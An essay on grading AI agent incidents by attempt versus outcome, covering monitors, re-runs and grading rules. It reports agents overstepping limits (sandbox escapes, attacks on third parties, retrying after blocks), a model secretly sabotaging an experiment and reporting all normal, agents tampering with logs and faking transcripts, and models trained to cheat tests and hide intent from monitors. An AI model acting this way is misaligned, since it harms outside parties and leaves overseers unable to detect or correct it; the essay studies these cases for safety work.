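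Researchers used broader definitions before the US guidance appeared. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm but did not, though it acknowledges that no definition had general support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether their reporting systems explicitly include near misses. Neither approach establishes how serious a near miss is. The US guidance calls for each organisation to create its own severity scores and defers further work on them.

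### Scales that grade the agent's actions

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 events in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It gives each event two grades. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines them by the questions they answer:

- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not meant to have.
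- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, for instance by lying to the user or choosing a method because it was less likely to be noticed.

Each grade has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier, it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader places each event within its tier based on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing or reliably discover it. Seven of the events involve Opus 4.7, so independent checks on those scores would be useful.

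Neither grade depends on the amount of damage. If the agents in cases A and B sent the same command for the same reasons, they should receive the same grades, even though only one company lost its data. An agent that openly sent a disastrous command could rank below one that carefully concealed a harmless breach, because routine monitoring would have caught the open one. METR's scale measures how hard an agent is to control, which is only part of how dangerous it is. It also does not cover case F, in which the agent mistakes live data for a test copy, because the catalogue includes only deliberate acts.

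METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 events. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took "effective steps" to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. That wording makes the outcome matter again, because an agent that tried and failed to erase its logs would not change the finding.

Agents have since made attempts of that kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the breach during six days of work at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the cheating involved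 trying to tamper with logs. Any scheme would record the breach because it succeeded, but an outcome-based grade might not reflect the attempts to hide the evidence.

METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but included in the catalogue only the ones it thought most interesting after a quick review. It says there were probably further attempts that failed. The catalogue therefore shows what agents have done, but it can't be used to estimate how often they try.

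OpenAI continuously monitors its internal coding agents with a system that assigns severity levels. IT Brief UK reports that the company had run it for five months, on tens of millions of coding sessions. The highest level is for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming, and no real conversation reached it. About 1,000 conversations, or at most roughly one in 10,000 sessions, triggered moderate alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review.

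Employees triggered many of the moderate alerts by deliberately provoking the agents, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave unprompted (the law of entrapment draws a similar distinction). The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor can recognise scheming. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, which suggests it can catch visible misconduct, but employees would be least likely to notice and report successful scheming.

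*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 6 to grade how far a harmful action got after an agent received malicious instructions from an attacker. An agent scores 0 if it refuses the instructions, and 1 if it tries to follow them but a defence has removed the tool it needs. Permanently deleting a file scores 3, and sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record of it scores 6.

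On this scale, a completed deletion like the one in case A would be level 3 if an attacker had asked for it, and a blocked one would be level 1. A blocked theft with a planned cover-up would also be level 1, so the scale does not distinguish minor blocked attempts from grave ones. This makes sense for comparing defences, because a defence should get credit for turning a level 6 event into a level 1 event. The scale also showed that a defence with no recorded successful attacks had still let an agent act outside its permitted scope. But it is a misleading measure of the agent, because the agent's grade improves whenever somebody installs a better defence.

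*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, records incidents without choosing between attempt and outcome. One field shows whether a real party suffered a real consequence, and others show how the event came to light and whether the agent got past a safeguard. A failed attack in ordinary use can therefore be recorded as an attempt with no realised impact, while a controlled test that harms an outsider is recorded as having a realised impact.

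### Ten incidents and an alleged ricin plot

Few people have checked whether incident criteria pick out the events they are meant to. Gomez and colleagues built a set of eight and applied it to ten documented incidents. Their framework is for deciding whether an event needs an international response, and it works like a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the event?
2. Does the event fall within the scheme's scope?
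3. Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
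8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome for each event is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". The third question resembles an international health rule that requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think early escalation makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

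Five incidents reached "escalate", two reached "alert" and three ended as "discard". One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, an online platform for agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The realised harm was level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but criminals could have caused level 4 or 5 harm. The event was not discarded because the assessment included a question about near misses.

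An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had disrupted, was rated "discard" under the framework. The reason appears to have been doubt about AI's role, rather than the fact that nobody was poisoned. Nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and he already had basic knowledge of toxicology. If investigators had established that a model helped with the poison, the plot would have required immediate escalation under the third question, whether or not it succeeded.

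The first question can still remove a case before anyone asks how dangerous it was, because police who stop a plot early may not yet know what an AI system contributed. The framework does allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role, but a separate "awaiting evidence" result would seem better than "discard" for a possible weapons plot.

Under the same questions, AISI's incident would probably rate as an "alert", since it caused no severe harm but revealed a weakness that other testers might share. The rating could be higher if reviewers treated the agent's conduct as a loss of developer control. The fourth question would also help reviewers group the agent's separate actions by their common cause. California's law has no provision for adding related events together.

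Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors for their framework and excluded intent. They argue that officials can rarely determine intent during a first assessment and don't need to know it to decide whether to escalate. The health rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The argument is convincing for the first hours of an emergency, but less so for an engineer who has the agent's full logs and must decide what to fix, because a mistaken deletion and a deliberate one need different repairs.

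The test also used a small sample, and the same team designed the framework and judged the results. Different assessors might have answered some questions differently. Only a few of the ten incidents involved averted harm, so the test is better evidence of how the framework handles large or gradual harms than of how it would rank blocked agent actions against each other.

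## What do attempts and outcomes each reveal about a system's dispositions?

A company that records only harm learns little about how its agents tend to behave. Harm occurs only when an agent attempts something harmful and a safeguard misses it, so an absence of recorded harm may mean that the agent rarely tries or that the safeguard rarely fails. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought that a failed crime could show as much about a person's disposition as a successful one. For AI agents, simple arithmetic shows how much more attempts can reveal than outcomes.

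### Two models with clean records

Suppose a company runs two models for 10,000 sessions each. The safer model tries to delete a customer database in 0.1 per cent of its sessions, and the riskier one in 1 per cent. A safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts by either model.

| | Safer model | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deletions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of no deletion at all | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

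In each session, the riskier model has a one-in-100 chance of attempting a deletion, and the safeguard has a one-in-100 chance of missing any attempt. The chance of a deletion is therefore one in 10,000 per session, and the chance of no deletions in 10,000 sessions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent.

A model that tries to delete customer data about 100 times can therefore easily end up with a clean record. If a reviewer starts out thinking that a record is equally likely to have come from either model, finding that it is clean raises the probability that it came from the safer model only from 50 to 71 per cent.

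Attempt counts separate the two models almost perfectly. If the reviewer draws the line at 40 attempts, the chance of mistaking one model for the other is less than one in 100 billion. Even 1,000 sessions would usually be enough. The safer model would make about one attempt and the riskier one about ten, so a reviewer who drew the line at five would classify the safer model correctly more than 99 per cent of the time and the riskier one 97 per cent.

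If the reviewer looked only at harm, they would need about 33,000 harm-free sessions to favour the safer model by 20 to 1. Over that many sessions, the riskier model would destroy three databases on average.

Ranking the models by harm can even put them in the wrong order if their safeguards differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a second model) approves or blocks risky commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With a safeguard that had this miss rate, the safer model would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one deletion in 10,000 sessions, compared with 63 per cent for the riskier model with the better safeguard.

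The harm rate is still the right figure for a customer who wants to know how often this model, with this safeguard, will lose data. Outcomes also test the safeguard, but only over many attempts. A safeguard that misses one attempt in ten would stop ten in a row 35 per cent of the time.

In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking exercise, two models differed in their attempts but not in their outcomes. AISI found no real-world harm from any run, but agents acted beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally inclined to do this and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 1 in 60 chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for at most one of those ten runs.

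However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Because one agent can raise the whole count by encouraging others, the difference between the models is less certain than the calculation indicates.

### Returning a model to the same moment

Reviewers can rerun a model from the moment before an attempted action and count how often it makes the same attempt, which a court cannot do with a defendant who fired a shot. The results can change how reviewers interpret the log of a single run.

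An internal research model broke into a company's application and then stopped, but re-runs suggest that stopping at that point was unusual. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. The original log alone suggests a model that backs off when it realises its target is real, and a court that saw only that session might have given a human who did the same credit for abandoning the attack.

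If the 5.5 per cent chance of stopping applied independently to every further ten actions, the model would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. But if its decisions were closely linked, a run that didn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Longer re-runs could help answer this, though even a model that eventually stops could do a lot of damage in 500 actions.

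How often the model backed off also depended on what it was thinking about. It backed off in none of the re-runs where Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and in all of those where Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. With a neutral opening sentence, it backed off in 14 per cent of re-runs, so some of the change may come from interfering with the reasoning, whatever the added sentence says.

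When the model was given a clear way to abandon the task just after its target had gone down, it always took it. When it was given the same option later, while debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of re-runs. A reviewer who recorded only "attacks third parties" would miss that the model had no approved way to stop in the original session, which is the easiest condition to fix.

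Re-run rates also depend on what the reviewer counts. Mythos 5 acted against outside systems in 45 per cent of re-runs that covered five turns from the point where it committed to uploading malware. In a separate test from the same point, it went ahead on the next turn in about 77 per cent of re-runs. The two tests must have used different measures of going ahead, because five turns should give a model more opportunities to act than one.

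These experiments require access to the model, so usually only its developer can run them. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Other models in the same position

Anthropic also put other models into three of the recorded sessions, just before the original model did something harmful, and sampled one turn. The table shows the approximate share of re-runs in which the original model and two newer ones did not take the harmful action.

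| Session | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23 per cent | 100 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Internal research model | Near 0 | Near 0 | 75 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | 17 per cent | 48 per cent | 82 per cent |

Across three rather similar hacking exercises, Mythos 5.1 was fairly consistent, but Opus 5 ranged from almost never holding back to always holding back, so no single rate would describe its disposition.

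Anthropic warns that how a model acts in a single turn after another model's actions does not reliably predict what it would do in its own session. The comparison would also tend to make the original model look worse than the others, because Anthropic chose these moments for the fact that the original model had gone wrong there.

In a longer test, re-runs started from the moment when the research model had recognised the real company. The research model backed off in 5.5 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.1 in about 14 per cent. The other seven substitute models backed off less often than the research model, and most never did. The research model's low rate may therefore reflect the difficulty of stopping after hundreds of hostile actions as much as it reflects the model itself.

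Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to see what models do from the beginning. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into somebody else's system. Over 150 runs, the rate was 82 per cent for Mythos 5, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

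That is good evidence that Mythos 5 was more willing to cause harm in this scenario, but the percentages are poor estimates of ordinary behaviour:

- An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.
- Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions.
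- In every harmful run, the model seemed to believe that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right.

The ranking also changed with the task. In a second set of simulations, which covered ordinary software and data work, models could finish only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70 per cent, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this. Sonnet 4.6 had taken severely harmful actions in only 27 per cent of the hacking runs, a smaller share than either of the newer models.

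In a third simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight released models attacked the company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. These attempts caused no real damage, but they revealed a dangerous effect of the training.

### What distorts an attempt count

Companies usually count what their monitors flag, which includes false alarms. Anthropic found that the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. Because attempts are also rare, even this low rate could make false alarms a large share of the count.

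Suppose the classifier judges one command in each of the 10,000 sessions and catches 83 per cent of real attempts. It would flag about 48 commands from the safer model and 123 from the riskier one, so a tenfold difference in attempts becomes a difference of about 2.5 times in flagged commands. If it judges 100 commands per session and the number of real attempts stays the same, it would flag about 4,008 and 4,083 commands. That gap is smaller than the random variation between two such counts.

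The same problem makes some published figures hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a blocked command, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless commands has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block, so the figure could include many real attempts or very few.

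Checking flags by hand helps, although people sometimes dismiss valid ones. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

Even a correct block doesn't show why the agent acted. Anthropic gives four possible reasons:

- The agent is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
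- It makes an honest mistake, such as thinking that a shared resource is a test copy.
- An attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read.
- The agent is pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice.

The classifier blocks a dangerous command in all four cases, so a count of blocks combines four quite different dispositions. The classifier also treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. If an agent tries to share a harmless debugging script through a public site, blocking it may be sensible even if the agent isn't trying to leak anything.

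Boundary testing is especially easy to overcount. AISI says that agents often explore their surroundings to learn what they can access, and that none of the agents in its exercise tried to break out of the test environment. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that ends an evaluation when a model tries to "aggressively probe or escape" it. Reviewers still have to decide where ordinary exploration becomes aggressive. They could record exploration and aggressive probing separately, and count an action as aggressive only if the agent used the access it found or tried to get past a restriction.

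Uneven detection can be just as misleading. In the study of Anthropic's auto mode, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. If an agent made 100 such attempts, a company that relied on people would record about 14 and one that used the classifier would record about 89. The testers were in an artificial environment and may have cared less than they would about their own code, but the gap is large. It also grew over a session, as the testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

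A reviewer who knows the detection rate can correct the count by dividing it by that rate, but this works only if the rate is the same for both models, and it may not be. When Anthropic applied auto mode to its recorded incidents, the classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. The research model's rate may have been low because its attack looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. The research model would have looked by far the safest of the three if judged by its number of blocks.

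A different monitor, which reads sessions afterwards, would have caught the research model, but probably only because the model's output identified the harm. Counting the cases that monitor catches could make a candid model look worse than one that did the same thing without comment.

Some attempts never reach a monitor. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Its first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth incident. Agents can also interfere with the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were fake, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

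The number of opportunities matters too. The four incidents in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts should be compared with the number of sessions in which the model had internet access and a task it couldn't complete. Dividing by all 481 million gives a misleading rate of about one in 120 million, because most of those sessions probably gave the model no comparable opportunity.

Impossible tasks can sharply raise the number of attempts. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. In a fair comparison, evaluators would give both models the same mix of solvable and impossible tasks and report the results for each type separately. Attempts on impossible tasks should still count, since real users also give agents broken tasks, but they shouldn't be treated as representative of the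 agent's overall behavior.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The second effect seems likely in Anthropic's simulations, where the model believed something was fake in every severely harmful run.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in a simulated AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, but its managers had overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

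In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. The difference is far too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Lynch and colleagues also point out that the one model that often sabotaged in secret was the one that most often suspected a test, so the sabotage and the suspicion might both come from recognizing the scenario.

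They caution against using the results to rank models. They had adjusted the scenario while testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another version might have provoked sabotage in the others. Also, a model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate as high as 16 per cent, by the method they used for their error margins.

Starting from real conversations may reduce both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. This tests the new model on what users really ask, in a setting that looks less like a test. The Decoder reports that in 92 per cent of cases the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or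 less common.

OpenAI also tried this with WildChat, an older public collection of conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were roughly proportional to those in real use, with a correlation of 0.65. The predictions help distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they leave more than half of the variation unexplained. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because a long session requires a realistic opening and a realistic response to every command.

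### If the agent expects a safeguard to stop it

An agent that runs a delete command and expects it to work is willing to lose the data. If the agent is certain a filter will block the command, or knows its credentials don't allow deletion, it is not trying to delete anything.

Many cases will probably lie between these. An agent might reason that a command could be dangerous but that the filter will catch it if it is. This is closer to recklessness than to an innocent test, because the agent has noticed the risk and left the decision to a safeguard that may fail. If the filter misses 17 per cent of dangerous commands, about one in six of the dangerous commands issued this way would do harm.

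Re-running the model can help to tell these agents apart. Suppose an agent sends the command in 50 of 100 re-runs when it believes the filter is on. The reviewer then tells it that the filter is off:

- If it now sends the command in five re-runs, it was mostly relying on the filter.
- If it still sends it in about 50, the filter made little difference to its decision.
- If it sends it in 90, the filter had been deterring it, and the original count understated the danger.

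The announcement could itself make the agent suspect a test, so the reviewer should vary the wording and include a neutral message for comparison.

An agent's behavior after a block also reveals something about its dispositions. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block and, as Anthropic explains, tells it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. An agent that tries again after this message has less excuse than one that has seen only "permission denied". The number of retries is a limited guide, however, because auto mode hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This cutoff can hide the difference between an agent that would have stopped at four tries and one that would have made 50.

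In a small number of re-runs from the incidents, Anthropic found clear differences between the models. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, though it kept gathering information. The internal research model rarely continued its attack. Mythos 5 often retried similar actions with simple changes, which the classifier also blocked. Grading by outcome would not distinguish Mythos 5's repeated attempts from the other models' decisions to stop.

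## Should severity follow the attempt, the outcome or both?

Before a company can compare Mythos 5's repeated attempts with a single successful deletion, it has to decide whether its severity grades measure what the agent tried to do, what happened, or both.

### Four rules for the same six events

A company could choose from four rules:

- The outcome-only rule grades the harm that occurred.
- The full-attempt rule grades what the agent was trying to do, as if it had succeeded.
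- The discount rule starts from the same grade but takes off one level if the agent failed. The agent loses the discount if it had done everything it believed necessary, or if only an outside interruption stopped it from finishing.
- The two-grade rule gives one grade for conduct and another for harm. The conduct grade covers recklessness as well as attempts, and a reviewer can lower it if the agent genuinely gave up.

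The discount rule copies section 2X1.1 of the US federal sentencing guidelines.

The six endings to the database example show where the rules differ. The agent has to cut a storage bill without touching live customer data. Knowingly deleting the live database scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The table depends on assumptions about what the agent believed. In B and C, it expected its command to work. In D, it thought the invented customers were real. In E, it reread its instructions and withdrew the command before answering the confirmation prompt. In F, it was allowed to delete test copies, noticed that this one might be live, and deleted it without checking.

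| Case | Outcome only | Full attempt | Discount | Two grades (conduct, harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the deletion succeeds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, 4 |
| B: a monitor blocks it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| C: the credentials do not allow it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| D: the database is a decoy | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| E: the agent withdraws the command | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2, 0 |
| F: the agent mistakes live data for a test copy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2, 4 |

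In B, the data is intact, so the outcome-only grade is 0. The full-attempt rule gives a 4 because the agent was trying to delete live data. The discount rule also gives a 4 because the agent had no steps left to take.

The grades for C are the same, although that agent finished its part without interruption before the server refused. The discount depends on what the agent believed was necessary, so the missing permission doesn't lower the grade. In D, no customer lost anything, but the attempt again gets a 4 because of what the agent believed. Both attempts would have been graded 0 if the agents had known the truth.

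Each rule gives the withdrawal in E a different grade. The full-attempt rule follows English law and ignores the change of mind. The discount rule takes off one level because the agent had a step left and chose to stop. Without the confirmation prompt, the discount rule would give a 4, and an agent that cancelled its own command would get the same grade as one that a monitor had to stop. The conduct grade of 2 is lower because the agent stopped, but still counts the command it sent. Adding the Model Penal Code's defence of abandonment would reduce both attempt grades to 0. That seems too generous after a single session, because a model that stops once may carry on in most re-runs.

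In F, the customers have lost their records, so the outcome-only grade is 4. Both attempt rules give a 0 because the agent was trying to delete a test copy, which it was allowed to do. A company would struggle to defend a 0 to its customers. Either attempt rule would therefore need a separate provision for recklessness, whereas the two-grade rule counts recklessness in its conduct grade.

### What each rule does well

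Outcomes are easier to verify. An engineer can check whether a database still exists, but finding out what an agent believed may take logs, written reasoning and re-runs. Outcomes also matter most to the people who suffered the loss. A car rental firm that can't find its bookings needs them back, whatever the agent intended. A company also needs to know what harm was done to decide whose data to restore first and whom to notify.

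Outcome-based grading also limits the caseload. Schulhofer rejected most arguments for punishing by results, but he accepted one for petty intentional crimes such as simple assault. If every minor failed attempt carried the full penalty, officials would have too much discretion over which ones to pursue. A company has a similar reason not to open a full investigation each time a monitor stops an agent from deleting a temporary file.

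Under the full-attempt rule, a company learns about a dangerous tendency before anybody loses data. Other industries also learn from events that caused no loss. For example, Gomez and colleagues point out that the Basel II rules for banks treat near misses as information for managing risk. The rule also doesn't reward luck, since it gives the agents in A and B the same grade.

The best argument for the discount rule is that an agent stopped early might never have deleted the database. A fixed discount allows for that doubt, and two reviewers can apply it in the same way. But it takes off one level whether the agent was still looking for credentials or about to answer the last prompt, although the doubt is much greater in the first case. Re-runs are a better guide where they are possible. If the agent deletes the database in 90 of 100 re-runs, the attempt should get little or no discount.

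With two grades, a reader can see that B needs an investigation but no recovery work, and that F needs both. The difficulty comes when somebody wants a single ranking:

| Way of combining the two grades | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Multiply them | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the higher one | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Multiplying the two grades gives the blocked deletion a score of zero, and taking the higher one gives all three events the same score. Choosing a formula means deciding how much attempts and outcomes should count, and using two grades was meant to leave that question open.

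A company can mostly avoid this by keeping two lists, one that ranks repairs by harm and one that ranks investigations by conduct. Reporting to a regulator is harder, because a reporting duty needs a threshold. A rule that required a report when either grade reached 4 would cover every case except E. That would be reasonable for customer databases, but it would produce far more reports than a rule based on harm alone.

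### Where the comparison with punishment breaks down

In 2015, Swiss police seized an AI program called Random Darknet Shopper and the items it had bought, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The program was part of an art project and had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week in an online marketplace. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use it to introduce a harder case, in which an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, but no person is criminally at fault. They ask whether the law should then punish the system itself.

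A court may not punish people more than they deserve, even if a harsher sentence would prevent other crimes. Abbott and Sarch think this limit does not protect AI systems, because such systems have no interests or well-being that punishment could damage. If so, the complaint that it is unfair to punish one shooter more than another because of a stumble does not directly apply to two copies of an agent. The reasons for grading the copies' identical commands alike are practical, such as finding the fault that both copies share.

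Deterrence also works differently for AI systems. Punishing a thief may discourage that thief (specific deterrence) and other people (general deterrence) from stealing. Abbott and Sarch expect neither effect on current AI systems, which do not respond to criminal penalties. But destroying a profitable system would cost its developers, owners and users money, which might make them more careful.

Abbott and Sarch worry that punishing AI could harm people who had done nothing wrong. They also worry that it would suggest AI is as responsible for its actions as humans are, and so encourage claims that AI has rights. They conclude that lawmakers should make modest changes to the criminal law for people and perhaps expand civil liability.

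Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, reply that some AI agents could be easier to deter than people. Their example is a trading agent whose goal is to maximise profit. It discovers it can make money by spoofing, which means placing large orders it intends to cancel. They argue that nobody can meaningfully blame the agent, because it can't understand why spoofing is wrong. But if it chooses whichever action has the highest expected value, a large enough penalty will change its choice.

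Suppose spoofing would earn $100,000 and the authorities catch one case in ten. A penalty of more than $1 million would make the expected cost higher than the gain. However, the agent could respond by becoming harder to catch. If it halved the chance of detection, even a $1.5 million penalty would have an expected cost of only $75,000, which is less than the gain.

This form of deterrence works only for agents that calculate expected value and include the penalty in it. Agents built on language models don't generally use an explicit formula to do this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends penalties for AI agents on the broader ground that agents behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results, whether or not they feel fear or disappointment. That reasoning may support penalties that get in the way of an agent's goal, but an entry in an incident database doesn't get in the way, and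 the agent may never see it.

Developers could try to make agents care about penalties, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put its finances before its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Another difference is that a model can run as many copies. Prison keeps a dangerous person away from potential victims, but if a company switches off the copy that sent the delete command, every other copy can still send it. Although the grade applies to one event, the fix usually has to cover every copy of the model, or every place where copies have the same access.

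The consequences of a grade therefore fall on people and companies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests dividing the duties among them. Developers could be required to ensure that their agents follow the law, deployers could be strictly liable (without proof of fault) when agents don't, and users could be required to avoid illegal agents. To assess deterrence under such a system, we should ask what developers and deployers will do to get better grades.

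### What companies would do to improve their grades

Under the outcome-only rule, a company whose monitor blocked 100 deletions has no incidents to explain and can leave the agent unchanged until the monitor misses one. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a related warning in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, where he compares developers who "patch the marginal issue over and over" to people sitting on a time bomb.

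Grading agents by their attempts gives companies a reason not to look for attempts. A company that keeps full logs will find more attempts than one that keeps only error messages, so the more careful company's agent will look worse. The company may also hesitate to share what it finds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. The paper recommends specifying which activity logs, system documents and tool details a company must keep for investigators. A grading scheme could support this recommendation by assuming, when a company has kept no logs, that the agent expected its command to work.

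The number of attempts could also overwhelm reviewers. At OpenAI, agents circumvented restrictions in less than 1 per cent of the traffic the company monitored, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. Suppose the real figure was 0.1 per cent of sessions. Ten million sessions would produce 10,000 cases, and grading them at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a person's working year. Reviewers can reduce the load by grading each attempt by the harm it would have done, and then checking only a sample of those with low grades, such as attempts to delete a temporary file.

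Training the agent until the signs of misconduct disappear is a more dangerous way to improve the grades. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards some of a model's outputs and penalises others. If the model loses reward when a monitor flags its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving its plan out of the reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes a 2025 OpenAI finding that models penalised for such thoughts learned to conceal their intentions and expressed the thoughts less often, but most of the misbehaviour continued.

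In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect and then tried to reverse it. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on programming tasks in which it could see some of the tests its code had to pass. They rewarded it for passing those tests and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to cheat by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

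To repair it, Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning that made the model's answer more predictable than its other reasoning for the same task did. They also limited how far the model could change which answers followed from a given piece of reasoning, which made it harder for the model to invent a private code. This second round of training didn't use the monitor's verdicts, so it didn't teach the model to evade a particular monitor.

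| | After training to evade the monitor | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3 per cent | 26.6 per cent |
| Cheating solutions that the monitor caught | 1.4 per cent | 37.4 per cent |
| Other solutions that it wrongly flagged | 2.9 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Flags to expect per 1,000 solutions | About 16 | About 128 |

The last row follows from the other three. The repair cut cheating by more than two-thirds, but the number of flags would rise eightfold. A company that graded its model by flagged attempts would think the repair had made the model much worse. Before the repair, the monitor was more likely to flag a solution that didn't cheat than one that did.

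Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained a small model to evade the monitor, so their figures do not measure how much concealment ordinary training causes. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60 per cent of the cheating.

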